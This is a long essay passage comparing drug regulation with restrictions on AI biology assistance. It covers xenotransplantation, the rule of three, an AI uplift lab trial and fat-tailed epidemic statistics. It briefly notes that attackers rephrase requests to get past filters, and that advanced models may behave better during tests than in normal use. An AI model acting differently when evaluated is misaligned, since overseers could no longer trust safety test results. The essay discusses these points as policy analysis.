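Drug regulators have long dealt with harm to people other than the patient, so drugs and dangerous AI differ less in who bears the risk than they first appear to. Most of thalidomide's victims were children whose mothers had taken it. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, and Gieringer's list of drug accidents includes a projection of about 150 deaths from it. A mother's consent is at least a reasonable substitute for her child's, because she normally wants the child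 to be healthy, whereas an attacker using AI has no such concern for the victims.

Each use of an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and gives resistant ones more room to spread, so one person's unnecessary treatment can make a stranger's infection harder to cure. Gieringer conceded in a footnote that information alone might not be enough in this case. Trials mainly measure whether an antibiotic helps the patients who take it, so approval does little to limit resistance, while prescription rules do more.

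Opioids are a less clear case. Pills prescribed for one person's pain often reach someone else, and American states keep registries of opioid prescriptions partly to prevent this. But many people harmed by diverted pills chose to take them, so they are not strictly third parties. Flanigan opposes prescription requirements even for opioids, arguing that addicted people can turn to the black market anyway. She would still allow shops to keep some drugs behind the counter, where a pharmacist could check that buyers were competent and the system could track drugs "that could be used in crimes." This looks much like verified access to AI.

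Bateman-House's example, the decongestant pseudoephedrine, is an even closer parallel. Criminals used it to make methamphetamine, so American stores now keep it behind the counter and limit how much anyone can buy. Bateman-House has allergies and finds this a nuisance, but she accepts it for public safety. Like a biology filter, the rule inconveniences many honest people to obstruct a few dishonest ones. The inconvenience is small, though, because honest buyers can still get the drug.

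If regulators may restrict drugs to protect third parties, it is hard to say where the restrictions should stop. *It Only Affects Me* (2022) argues that Flanigan's reasons for limiting antibiotics would also support limits on alcohol and on varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking but that some reports had linked to aggression. If so, she must accept much more regulation or give up the exception for antibiotics. A suspected risk can also turn out to be weak. In 2016 the FDA removed varenicline's most prominent warning about psychiatric effects after a large trial found no significant increase in them.

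### The pig virus scare

The closest precedent in medicine is xenotransplantation, the transplant of animal organs, tissue or cells into people. Human organs are scarce, and in the 1990s pigs looked like a solution. The British company Imutran bred pigs with a human gene meant to reduce rejection, and by the end of the decade 13 companies were doing research in the field (Cheng, 2015, *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*).

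In March 1997 the virologist Clive Patience and colleagues reported that retroviruses from pigs could infect human cells in the laboratory. Breeders can keep many other infections out of a herd with caesarean births and clean housing, but they cannot exclude these viruses this way because the viral genes are part of the pig's own DNA, as McGregor, Takeuchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *PERVading strategies and infectious risk for clinical xenotransplantation*. HIV, another retrovirus that came from animals, had already killed millions of people. A transplant would put pig tissue inside a patient whose immune system doctors had deliberately weakened, and scientists feared that a virus might adapt to humans in such a patient and then spread.

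FDA researchers confirmed the laboratory result, and the agency suspended xenotransplantation studies for five months. Before restarting, investigators had to revise their consent forms and set up procedures to screen the pigs and monitor the patients.

Fritz Bach, a Harvard transplant immunologist who was committed to the research, thought this was too little. In February 1998 he and eight co-authors called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplants. The title of their article, *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation: Individual benefit versus collective risk*, sums up the problem. A patient who agrees to the operation may gain a working kidney, but the patient's neighbors may catch a new disease without having agreed to the risk or gained anything from it. In a later article, Bach asked why doctors who may not impose a risk on one patient without consent should be free to impose one on a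 whole community.

Bach and his colleagues did not want to end the research. Welin describes their plan in *Starting clinical trials of xenotransplantation*. The public would first help decide how to monitor patients and what restrictions to place on them. Small trials would then run for a couple of years, followed by a pause to evaluate the results. Larger trials would begin only if the danger had not materialized.

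David Sachs, another Harvard transplant researcher, answered with what amounts to the drug lag argument. He and his colleagues agreed that caution was needed but thought the FDA and local review boards could provide it. They wrote that new national bodies would lead to "unnecessary delays and avoidable loss of life." The FDA's acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, said the call for a moratorium was a valuable part of the debate but that the agency preferred to set rules for doing the research responsibly.

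The early evidence was reassuring but limited. In 1998 researchers found no infection in ten Swedish patients who had received pig cells for diabetes, or in two others whose blood had been passed through pig kidneys. A larger study in 1999 found no infection in 160 patients. But most had been in a Russian experiment that passed their blood through pig tissue outside the body, a much briefer exposure than living with a pig organ for years. The virologist Robin Weiss warned that "no evidence of risk" was different from "evidence of no risk." Another team found that the virus infected mice with weakened immune systems after they received pig cells.

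Australia stopped human trials of xenotransplantation for five years, and Canada had a moratorium in practice after an unusual national consultation. Switzerland allowed trials with prior authorization. From 2001 a doctor in Mexico City put pig cells into at least 22 children with diabetes, two of them Canadian, until local authorities stopped the work after protests from scientists abroad. The Australian infectious disease specialist Peter Collignon had predicted this weakness in national rules, since patients could travel to wherever the rules were loosest and bring a virus back. In 2004 the World Health Assembly urged countries to allow xenotransplantation only under effective national control and surveillance.

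Sources disagree about the American response. *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status* (Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues, 2025) lists the United States among the countries that imposed a moratorium, while Cheng says the country rejected one. Both may be describing the same five-month suspension in different terms.

The research eventually recovered. Breeders can now edit pig genes to reduce rejection and to inactivate the retroviruses. The FDA has approved several small trials of pig kidneys and one in which a pig liver outside the body supports a patient whose own liver is failing. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors have found no sign of infection passing from carefully screened pigs to recipients or their close contacts. It still recommends lifelong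 monitoring of both groups. One recipient, Tim Andrews, lived with a pig kidney for a record 271 days before receiving a human one (Kuta, 2026, *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*).

None of this shows that the 1997 suspension was a mistake. The FDA had to act on what it knew, and the five-month delay probably caused few deaths, because rejection was still destroying pig organs. The longer bans elsewhere may have slowed the research, and the harm they did is harder to judge. The FDA has already faced a small chance that a treatment patients wanted would cause a pandemic, and it responded with a short halt, followed by screening and surveillance.

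These measures depended on knowing who the patients were. Welin worried that patients could still escape monitoring, because the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, lets volunteers leave a study at any time. He proposed that recipients agree before the operation to legally binding surveillance to protect the public, which would continue even if they left the scientific part of the study. He also thought doctors could ask them to agree to limits on sex and having children, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, had considered hardly acceptable. People with verified access to AI similarly identify themselves and accept checks in exchange for a benefit, but those checks cannot bind an attacker who uses someone else's account or an open model.

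Bach's "societal consent" is also hard to put into practice. As *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation* points out, a recipient's contacts keep meeting new people, so it is unclear where the need for consent would end. Asking everyone is impossible, and if each person had a veto, nothing risky would happen. That leaves approval through public institutions, which is much weaker than the consent a patient gives a surgeon.

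### Patients did not agree to the restriction either

Supporters of AI restrictions can say that the victims of an outbreak never accepted the risk. Critics can reply that patients never accepted the restrictions either, and that some may die for lack of a medicine AI could have helped researchers find sooner. Flanigan's remark about drug regulation applies here too. Consent alone can't settle the dispute, since restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted both impose risks on people who did not agree to them.

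One answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference in 1967 with two hospital cases. In one, doctors can use a limited supply of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. They may save the five and let the one die. In the other, making a gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, whom the doctors cannot move. Foot thought it clear that they must not make the gas, although the numbers are the same. On this view, a death from an outbreak that an AI system helped cause counts for more than a death from a disease that the system might have helped cure.

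Flanigan makes the good objection that a government that bans a drug does more than withhold its own help, because it threatens to punish people who are willing to provide the drug. She compares this to a law that bans doctors from performing abortions, which restricts women's rights even if it never punishes the women themselves. Similarly, someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does more than fail to help. If this is right, banning a safe and useful drug causes harm in much the same way as approving a dangerous one.

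The objection is weaker against current biology limits on AI than against the FDA, because developers set most of those limits themselves. A company whose system refuses a request is withholding its own help, whereas a government that orders the company to keep a model off the market is preventing the company from offering help.

A government may block help that would endanger others. In Philippa Foot's example, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes would kill another patient who cannot be moved. An official who stopped the hospital from making the gas would be right to do so, even though this would prevent a rescue. Banning a drug that threatens only its user is different, because there is nobody else to protect.

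But the comparison with the gas exaggerates the case against releasing an AI system. The fumes are certain to kill, and the hospital itself releases them. An AI system would contribute to an outbreak only if someone chose to cause one and the system gave that person real help. People generally blame a supplier less than the criminal, and they accept small risks to strangers for a good purpose, as when an ambulance speeds through traffic. So the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives some extra weight to the victims of an outbreak, but it doesn't justify every restriction regardless of how small the risk is.

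### What research ethics says about bystanders

Researchers face the same difficulty when an experiment could harm people outside it. American rules on human research require consent from the people being studied, who usually don't include a stranger infected by a volunteer, so ethicists have had to consider bystanders separately. In 2017 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health and an Army research institute considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. It concluded that such a study might be acceptable under some conditions but was premature. A major concern was that volunteers might infect their sexual partners and, through them, harm a fetus.

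Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, put the whole public in the position of those partners. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for work that could create a potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the question as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

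No one asked the public for individual consent in any of these cases. Officials weighed the benefits against the danger to bystanders and looked for safer ways to get the same benefits. Both steps make sense for AI, but a biology filter applies to everyone who uses the system, whereas a rule on gain-of-function research applies to a small number of laboratories whose own work creates the danger. Nearly all of the system's users are harmless, like the people who buy pseudoephedrine for their allergies.

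That makes it especially important to look for a safer alternative, and verified access is the obvious candidate. If a developer could have safely given vetted vaccine researchers full answers but did not, the people waiting for the vaccine have a reasonable complaint.

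## Can the danger be tested in advance, as a drug's can?

To weigh a tool's benefits against its danger to bystanders, officials need some idea of how large the danger is. Drug regulators get that idea from trials. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether trials could do the same for the most advanced AI models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. The article takes no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

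Under the FDA's approach, called approval regulation, the regulator requires tests and can veto the product. The threat of a veto gives firms a reason to test thoroughly, and the test results help the regulator decide sensibly when to use it. But the system only works under certain conditions, which drugs meet so well that people seldom notice them.

### What approval takes for granted

An approved drug varies little from one batch to the next, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients. AI models are harder to assess because developers and users keep changing them. They train a model further or connect it to new software, which changes its abilities even if its name stays the same. For example, the researchers who retrained Evo 2 on viral data produced a model that Evo 2's developers had never assessed.

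In biology, a chatbot with a filter carries very different risks from the same chatbot without one, so a regulator would have to decide which version it was approving. A thief could also copy and run a model that failed its tests, whereas a drug that fails its trials does little harm on a company's shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve a model's training as well as its release.

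Approval also requires a firm that is responsible for the product. Drug development is so expensive, and patents matter so much, that regulators generally know who is working on what. A company that wants approval for its next drug also has good reason to behave well with its current one. The makers of the leading chatbots are just as easy to identify, but companies that build products on their models may know little about how the models work, and the makers of specialized biology tools are scattered across dozens of countries.

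Carpenter and Ezell consider measurable risk perhaps the most important condition. A new drug could in theory harm people in many ways, but toxicologists know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. The regulator can then compare probabilities.

With AI there may be no probabilities to compare. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list what might happen but can't say how likely any of it is. The inequality for deciding whether to wait for a drug trial needs a value for *p*, the chance that the product is bad. If nobody can supply one, the regulator can't tell whether waiting is worthwhile. The problem is worse when nobody has imagined the harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests on financial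 institutions, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The biological risks of AI are easier to assess in advance than its risks as a whole, because epidemiologists already know a good deal about how outbreaks start and spread. But they don't know how likely it is that somebody will cause one with an AI system's help.

The regulator must also be able to see that the testing took place. A drug company can hardly hide a trial, because the FDA, hospitals and review boards all know about it. AI developers can test their models in private and choose what to publish. The Commerce Department's tests and California's disclosure law have improved this somewhat since 2024. Regulators' view of drug testing is incomplete too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85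 follow-up studies they had promised.

Finally, the rules must be enforceable. It is hard to sell an unapproved drug widely, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that governments could probably detect it, but modifying a published model takes far less. Foreign developers are a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. If another country approves a bad drug, most of the victims will be its own patients, while an outbreak that began with a foreign AI system could spread anywhere.

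Carpenter and Ezell write that the conditions for an FDA for AI may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drugs. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from the market but gave it no veto over new medicines, and the present system took most of a century to build. Pharmacologists and statisticians worked out much of what the FDA now requires while the agency was learning to regulate. Drug rules also improved after the thalidomide disaster, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI accidents may be too hard to recover from to learn this way. A pandemic could be one of those accidents.

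### Three divided by *n*

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a trial without accidents proves. Suppose that each patient who takes a drug has a chance *p* of a certain side effect. The chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the largest risk that is still plausible after a trial in which nothing went wrong, set that chance at 5%:

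(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from the new keyhole operations. Drug companies use the rule too. When no trial patient has had a particular side effect, regulators expect the company to put the upper limit on the risk at 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients studied, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

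Even a large phase 3 trial will usually miss a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 10,000. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014) point out in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* that doctors often discover rare reactions only after the drug is on sale and many different kinds of people are taking it. Drug trials were never meant to rule out rare disasters. Regulators accept this because a rare side effect harms a few patients at a time, and they can withdraw the drug once they notice.

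The whole concern with engineered pandemics is a rare disaster. A single trial would have to be something like a year of worldwide access to the AI system, so only one trial could be run each year.

| Experience without a single event | Highest risk still plausible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 3,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 per patient |
| 30,000 patients | 1 in 10,000 per patient |
| 4 years | about 53% per year |
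| 300 years | about 1% per year |

The public has had ChatGPT for roughly four years, and the absence of an AI-assisted pandemic in that time is almost no evidence of safety. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% would take about 300 years without such a pandemic, and the models would have to stay the same throughout. (The table gives the exact solution for four years because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials.)

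### Side effects don't adapt

The rule of three also assumes that the risk in the trial is the same as the risk afterwards. This is roughly true for a drug, because a patient's liver reacts the same way whether or not a regulator is watching. A rate measured in a fair sample of patients should therefore hold for similar patients later.

A malicious user can look for the weakest available system, rephrase a request after a refusal, or read the developer's published test results to see what they covered. Suppose that testers send a filter 1,000 dangerous requests and it blocks them all. The rule of three suggests that it would let through at most 0.3% of similar requests, but an attacker has reason to send different ones. Even if only 0.3% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 500 times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts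 wouldn't be independent, and the developer might notice and close the account. Developers can also adapt, which makes the original test result even less useful as a forecast.

Antibiotic resistance is the closest parallel in medicine, because bacteria change in response to the drug. But bacteria don't plan, and hospitals can track resistant strains as they spread.

The standard test is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. Red-teaming suits adaptive misuse better than a random sample would, but it only covers the attacks that testers think of. Training may also teach advanced models to behave better during tests than in ordinary use, as Carpenter and Ezell mention.

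### The nearest thing to a clinical trial

Researchers can still measure uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what people could do without it. The best attempt so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). Most of the team worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. They registered their main measure of success in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each one came from.

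The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The team assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals, safety training and a stock of materials, but no instructions.

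The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

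This uncertainty comes mostly from how few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

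Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The results surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This should worry anyone who bases an AI restriction on expert judgment alone, because these experts overestimated both how well novices would do and how much chatbots would help them.

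### Which models, and what came later

The trial tested models that are now well out of date. When it began, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several from OpenAI, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The developers' biology filters were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do without restrictions.

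Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is cheap compared with a typical phase 3 drug trial, but too slow to fit before a release, since developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model.

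Later work gives reasons to expect more uplift from newer models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task, in which only 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original analysis suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials, so most of the failures looked like a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a workable method. Bad chatbot advice therefore explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

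If all 12 successes came from those 29 people, about 41% of those with a sound plan succeeded in the lab. But the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, so better advice might not have helped the others as much.

AI already helps novices a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, and the 4.16-fold increase that summaries of the study often report is an odds ratio. AI made no real difference on one of the tests, which asked for long answers about virology.

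Most other studies are too small to settle much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test the AI company ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices used either Beam or an existing rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. The company acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

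Comparing a new model with one that people can already use is reasonable, since an attacker could use the old one. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, increases in danger that each look negligible could add up to a large one.

None of these laboratory trials covers trained biologists, either. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and are better at spotting wrong answers. Righetti agrees that trials with experts are needed but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to measure success in novel research.

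### Uplift is not the chance of an attack

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the most important number unknown. Let *a* be the number of people who seriously try to cause an outbreak in a year, *s* the chance that such an attempt succeeds without AI, and *u* the uplift. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is then

*a* × *s* × *u*

A trial can estimate *u*, but it gives no information about *a* and very little about *s*. Suppose *u* is 3. If two people try each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, the expected number of successful attacks with AI is 0.00006 a year. If 20 people try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 0.06, or a thousand times as many. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

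The formula is also too simple. AI might increase *a* by persuading more people that an attack is possible. Hong's team gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. If most attackers can't obtain them, better laboratory skills won't make much difference.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold. The median forecast probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only about twofold, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This may be partly because the study's definition of such an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

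Drug regulators have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints. Waiting to see whether a cancer drug lengthens patients' lives can take years, so the FDA often accepts evidence that it shrinks tumors. Uplift is a surrogate endpoint for attacks. Researchers have enough patients and deaths to test whether shrinking a tumor predicts longer survival, but there have been too few biological attacks to test whether uplift predicts them.

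### Perhaps the risk is just small

A sceptic can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because without data no one can show whether the danger is small or large. Carpenter and Ezell themselves warn regulators against adopting the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make a similar complaint about the rule of three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule puts the upper limit at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and the new one was probably similar. Combining that knowledge with the results from the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues put the risk at about 0.02%. A hospital that treated 1.8% as the real risk would reject the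 new agent for no good reason.

Similarly, nobody should believe that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 53% just because four quiet years can't rule it out. Biological attacks were very rare before chatbots existed, which is also evidence. The weakness in this reply is that it relies on the past being a good guide. Doctors had a similar product with a long record to compare with the contrast agent, but the two sides disagree about how far the record from before AI applies to people who have AI.

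The sceptic's argument is stronger when it compares approval with a restriction that nobody has to justify. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval makes firms run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator demands more evidence than firms would need for their own decisions. Doctors learn from the resulting trials how well a drug works and whom it harms, and a company with good results can sell its drug.

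A filter on an AI system requires no such evidence. Anthropic introduced its classifiers because it couldn't rule out that its model was dangerous, and the rule of three shows how long that can remain true. A restriction that lasts until somebody proves the risk negligible could last indefinitely. The 2025 trial didn't test whether filters work, since nobody in it used a model with the filters on. A third group using filtered models would have shown whether the filters reduce uplift, and could have shown how often they interfere with harmless work. Righetti says adding another model to such a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place.

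Developers can't fairly be asked to prove that a filter prevents attacks, which is as hard as proving that AI causes them. But they could reasonably be required to show that a filter reduces measured uplift, and to state in advance what results would make them loosen or tighten it. The US National Academies proposed something similar in 2025, an "if-then" strategy that ties closer scrutiny to observable warning signs, as *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains. For example, if researchers assemble a large dataset linking viruses' genes to how easily they spread, officials would start checking whether AI models can use it to design more transmissible viruses.

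Righetti wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop and early use helps reduce mistaken refusals. He accepts that a company may run a somewhat higher risk for a few months while it waits for the next trial, provided misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the model's safeguards if the results are bad.

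## How does a small chance of mass death change the calculation?

The inequality for deciding whether to delay a drug, *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *N* × *T*, needs a value for *H*, the deaths a bad product would cause. For a medicine, regulators can usually put a sensible upper limit on *H*. For an engineered epidemic, the only firm limit is the number of people alive, so even with a very small *p*, the expected deaths could outweigh the benefit of almost any drug. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability of an epidemic falls as its death toll rises.

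### Why drug disasters stay small

A drug that kills one in 1,000 patients kills about 1,000 people for every million who take it, and one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely. Even thalidomide, the worst accident on Gieringer's list, harmed roughly 10,000 children. Opioids are the hardest case, since overdoses involving prescription opioids killed nearly 300,000 Americans between 1999 and 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But those deaths built up over two decades, which gave officials time to respond, even if they responded badly.

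Epidemics grow by multiplication. If each infected person infects two others and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, a million in the twentieth and a billion in the thirtieth. A small difference in how easily a disease spreads can therefore greatly change the death toll. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can vary within ordinary limits while the number of deaths varies wildly.

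Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous events make up much of the expected total. Height has a thin tail, since the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. The usual formula for a fat tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution:

chance that an event kills more than *x* people = (*L*/*x*)ᵏ

Here *L* is the smallest event that counts, and *k* is the tail exponent. When *k* is 2, an event ten times as deadly is 100 times as rare, so the largest events add little to the average. It is ten times as rare when *k* is 1 and about three times as rare when *k* is 0.5, where the largest events dominate the average. If nothing limited the number of deaths, the average would be infinite for any *k* of 1 or less.

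### The record of past epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb estimated the exponent from 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, ranging from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in their data, and the five deadliest epidemics for about 87%.

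An average like this is unreliable because one more Black Death would change it completely. Cirillo and Taleb therefore used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that Dutch engineers have used to decide how high to build dikes. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62 (they report its inverse, 1.62) for epidemics that had killed more than about 200,000 people. Since no disease can kill more people than exist, they capped the toll at 7.7 billion. The average for epidemics above the threshold then came to 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record, which is too short to include the worst that could happen.

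They also checked whether bad data could have produced the result. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they left out up to seven epidemics. They conclude that it is a mistake to compare pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, and that precaution should guide policy when a risk is extreme and can spread through a whole system.

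Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution fits at least as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. The tail eventually falls faster than a power law's, and the average is finite. The power law fits about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its estimated exponent keeps rising as smaller epidemics are excluded, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

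Corral also objects that the list has large gaps. Between 735 and 1485 it contains only one new epidemic, the Black Death, but after 2000 it has about one every two years. Leaving out epidemics at random can't make up for those that nobody recorded.

These are good objections to the claim that epidemics follow a power law, but they give little reason to think the danger is small. With Corral's fitted values and a cap at the world's population, the average toll is about 11 million deaths per epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb's average for epidemics of all sizes is 7 million. Under either formula, a few huge epidemics cause most of the deaths.

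A separate dataset covering four centuries supports the same conclusion. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's length. They found that the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 400 years, and that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades because new diseases are passing from animals to people more often. Using computer simulations, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, although most years have no pandemic.

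All these figures describe mostly natural epidemics. Deliberate ones could have a fatter tail if attackers aimed for the greatest possible harm, or a thinner one if most attempts failed. There have been too few deliberate epidemics to tell which is more likely.

### The dismal theorem

Some economists have argued that a fat tail can make cost-benefit analysis unworkable. The best-known argument is the "dismal theorem" of Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), Weitzman considered how much people today should give up to provide one more dollar's worth of goods in an uncertain future. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poorer, so the answer depends on how poor the future might be.

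Economists often assume that a dollar is worth roughly 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose this is right, and that each further tenfold fall in income is ten times as rare.

| Future income, compared with today's | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
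| One hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the row above it, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this would mean that people today should give up almost everything they have to protect the future.

Weitzman's main contribution was to explain why the tail should be fat. If scientists knew exactly how widely climate damages could vary, the chance of extreme damage might fall off quickly, as in a bell curve. But they have to estimate that spread from limited evidence, and it may be wider than they think. Averaging over all the possible spreads fattens the tail. More evidence reduces this effect but never eliminates it.

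The economist William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under particular assumptions about uncertainty and about how strongly people dislike risk (Nordhaus, 2010). If each tenfold fall in income in the example were 1,000 times as rare as the one before, each row would add a tenth as much as the row above it, and the total would be finite. The total would also be finite if an extra dollar had some maximum value, however poor people became. A society that accepted the theorem would have to spend nearly everything on preventing any conceivable cause of ruin, and no society does this.

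In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the results depend heavily on how an analyst treats the worst cases. He had never recommended unlimited spending. An analyst can always avoid an infinite answer by limiting how bad things can get, but the choice of limit may then matter more than anything else in the calculation.

Epidemics don't meet the theorem's conditions if every death counts equally, because the number of deaths can't exceed the number of people. Expected deaths are therefore finite, and we can compare them with the deaths from a delayed drug. But Weitzman's modest lesson still applies, as a numerical example shows.

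### What forecasters expect

A comparison also needs an estimate of how much the restrictions reduce the chance of an epidemic. The most relevant forecasts come from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

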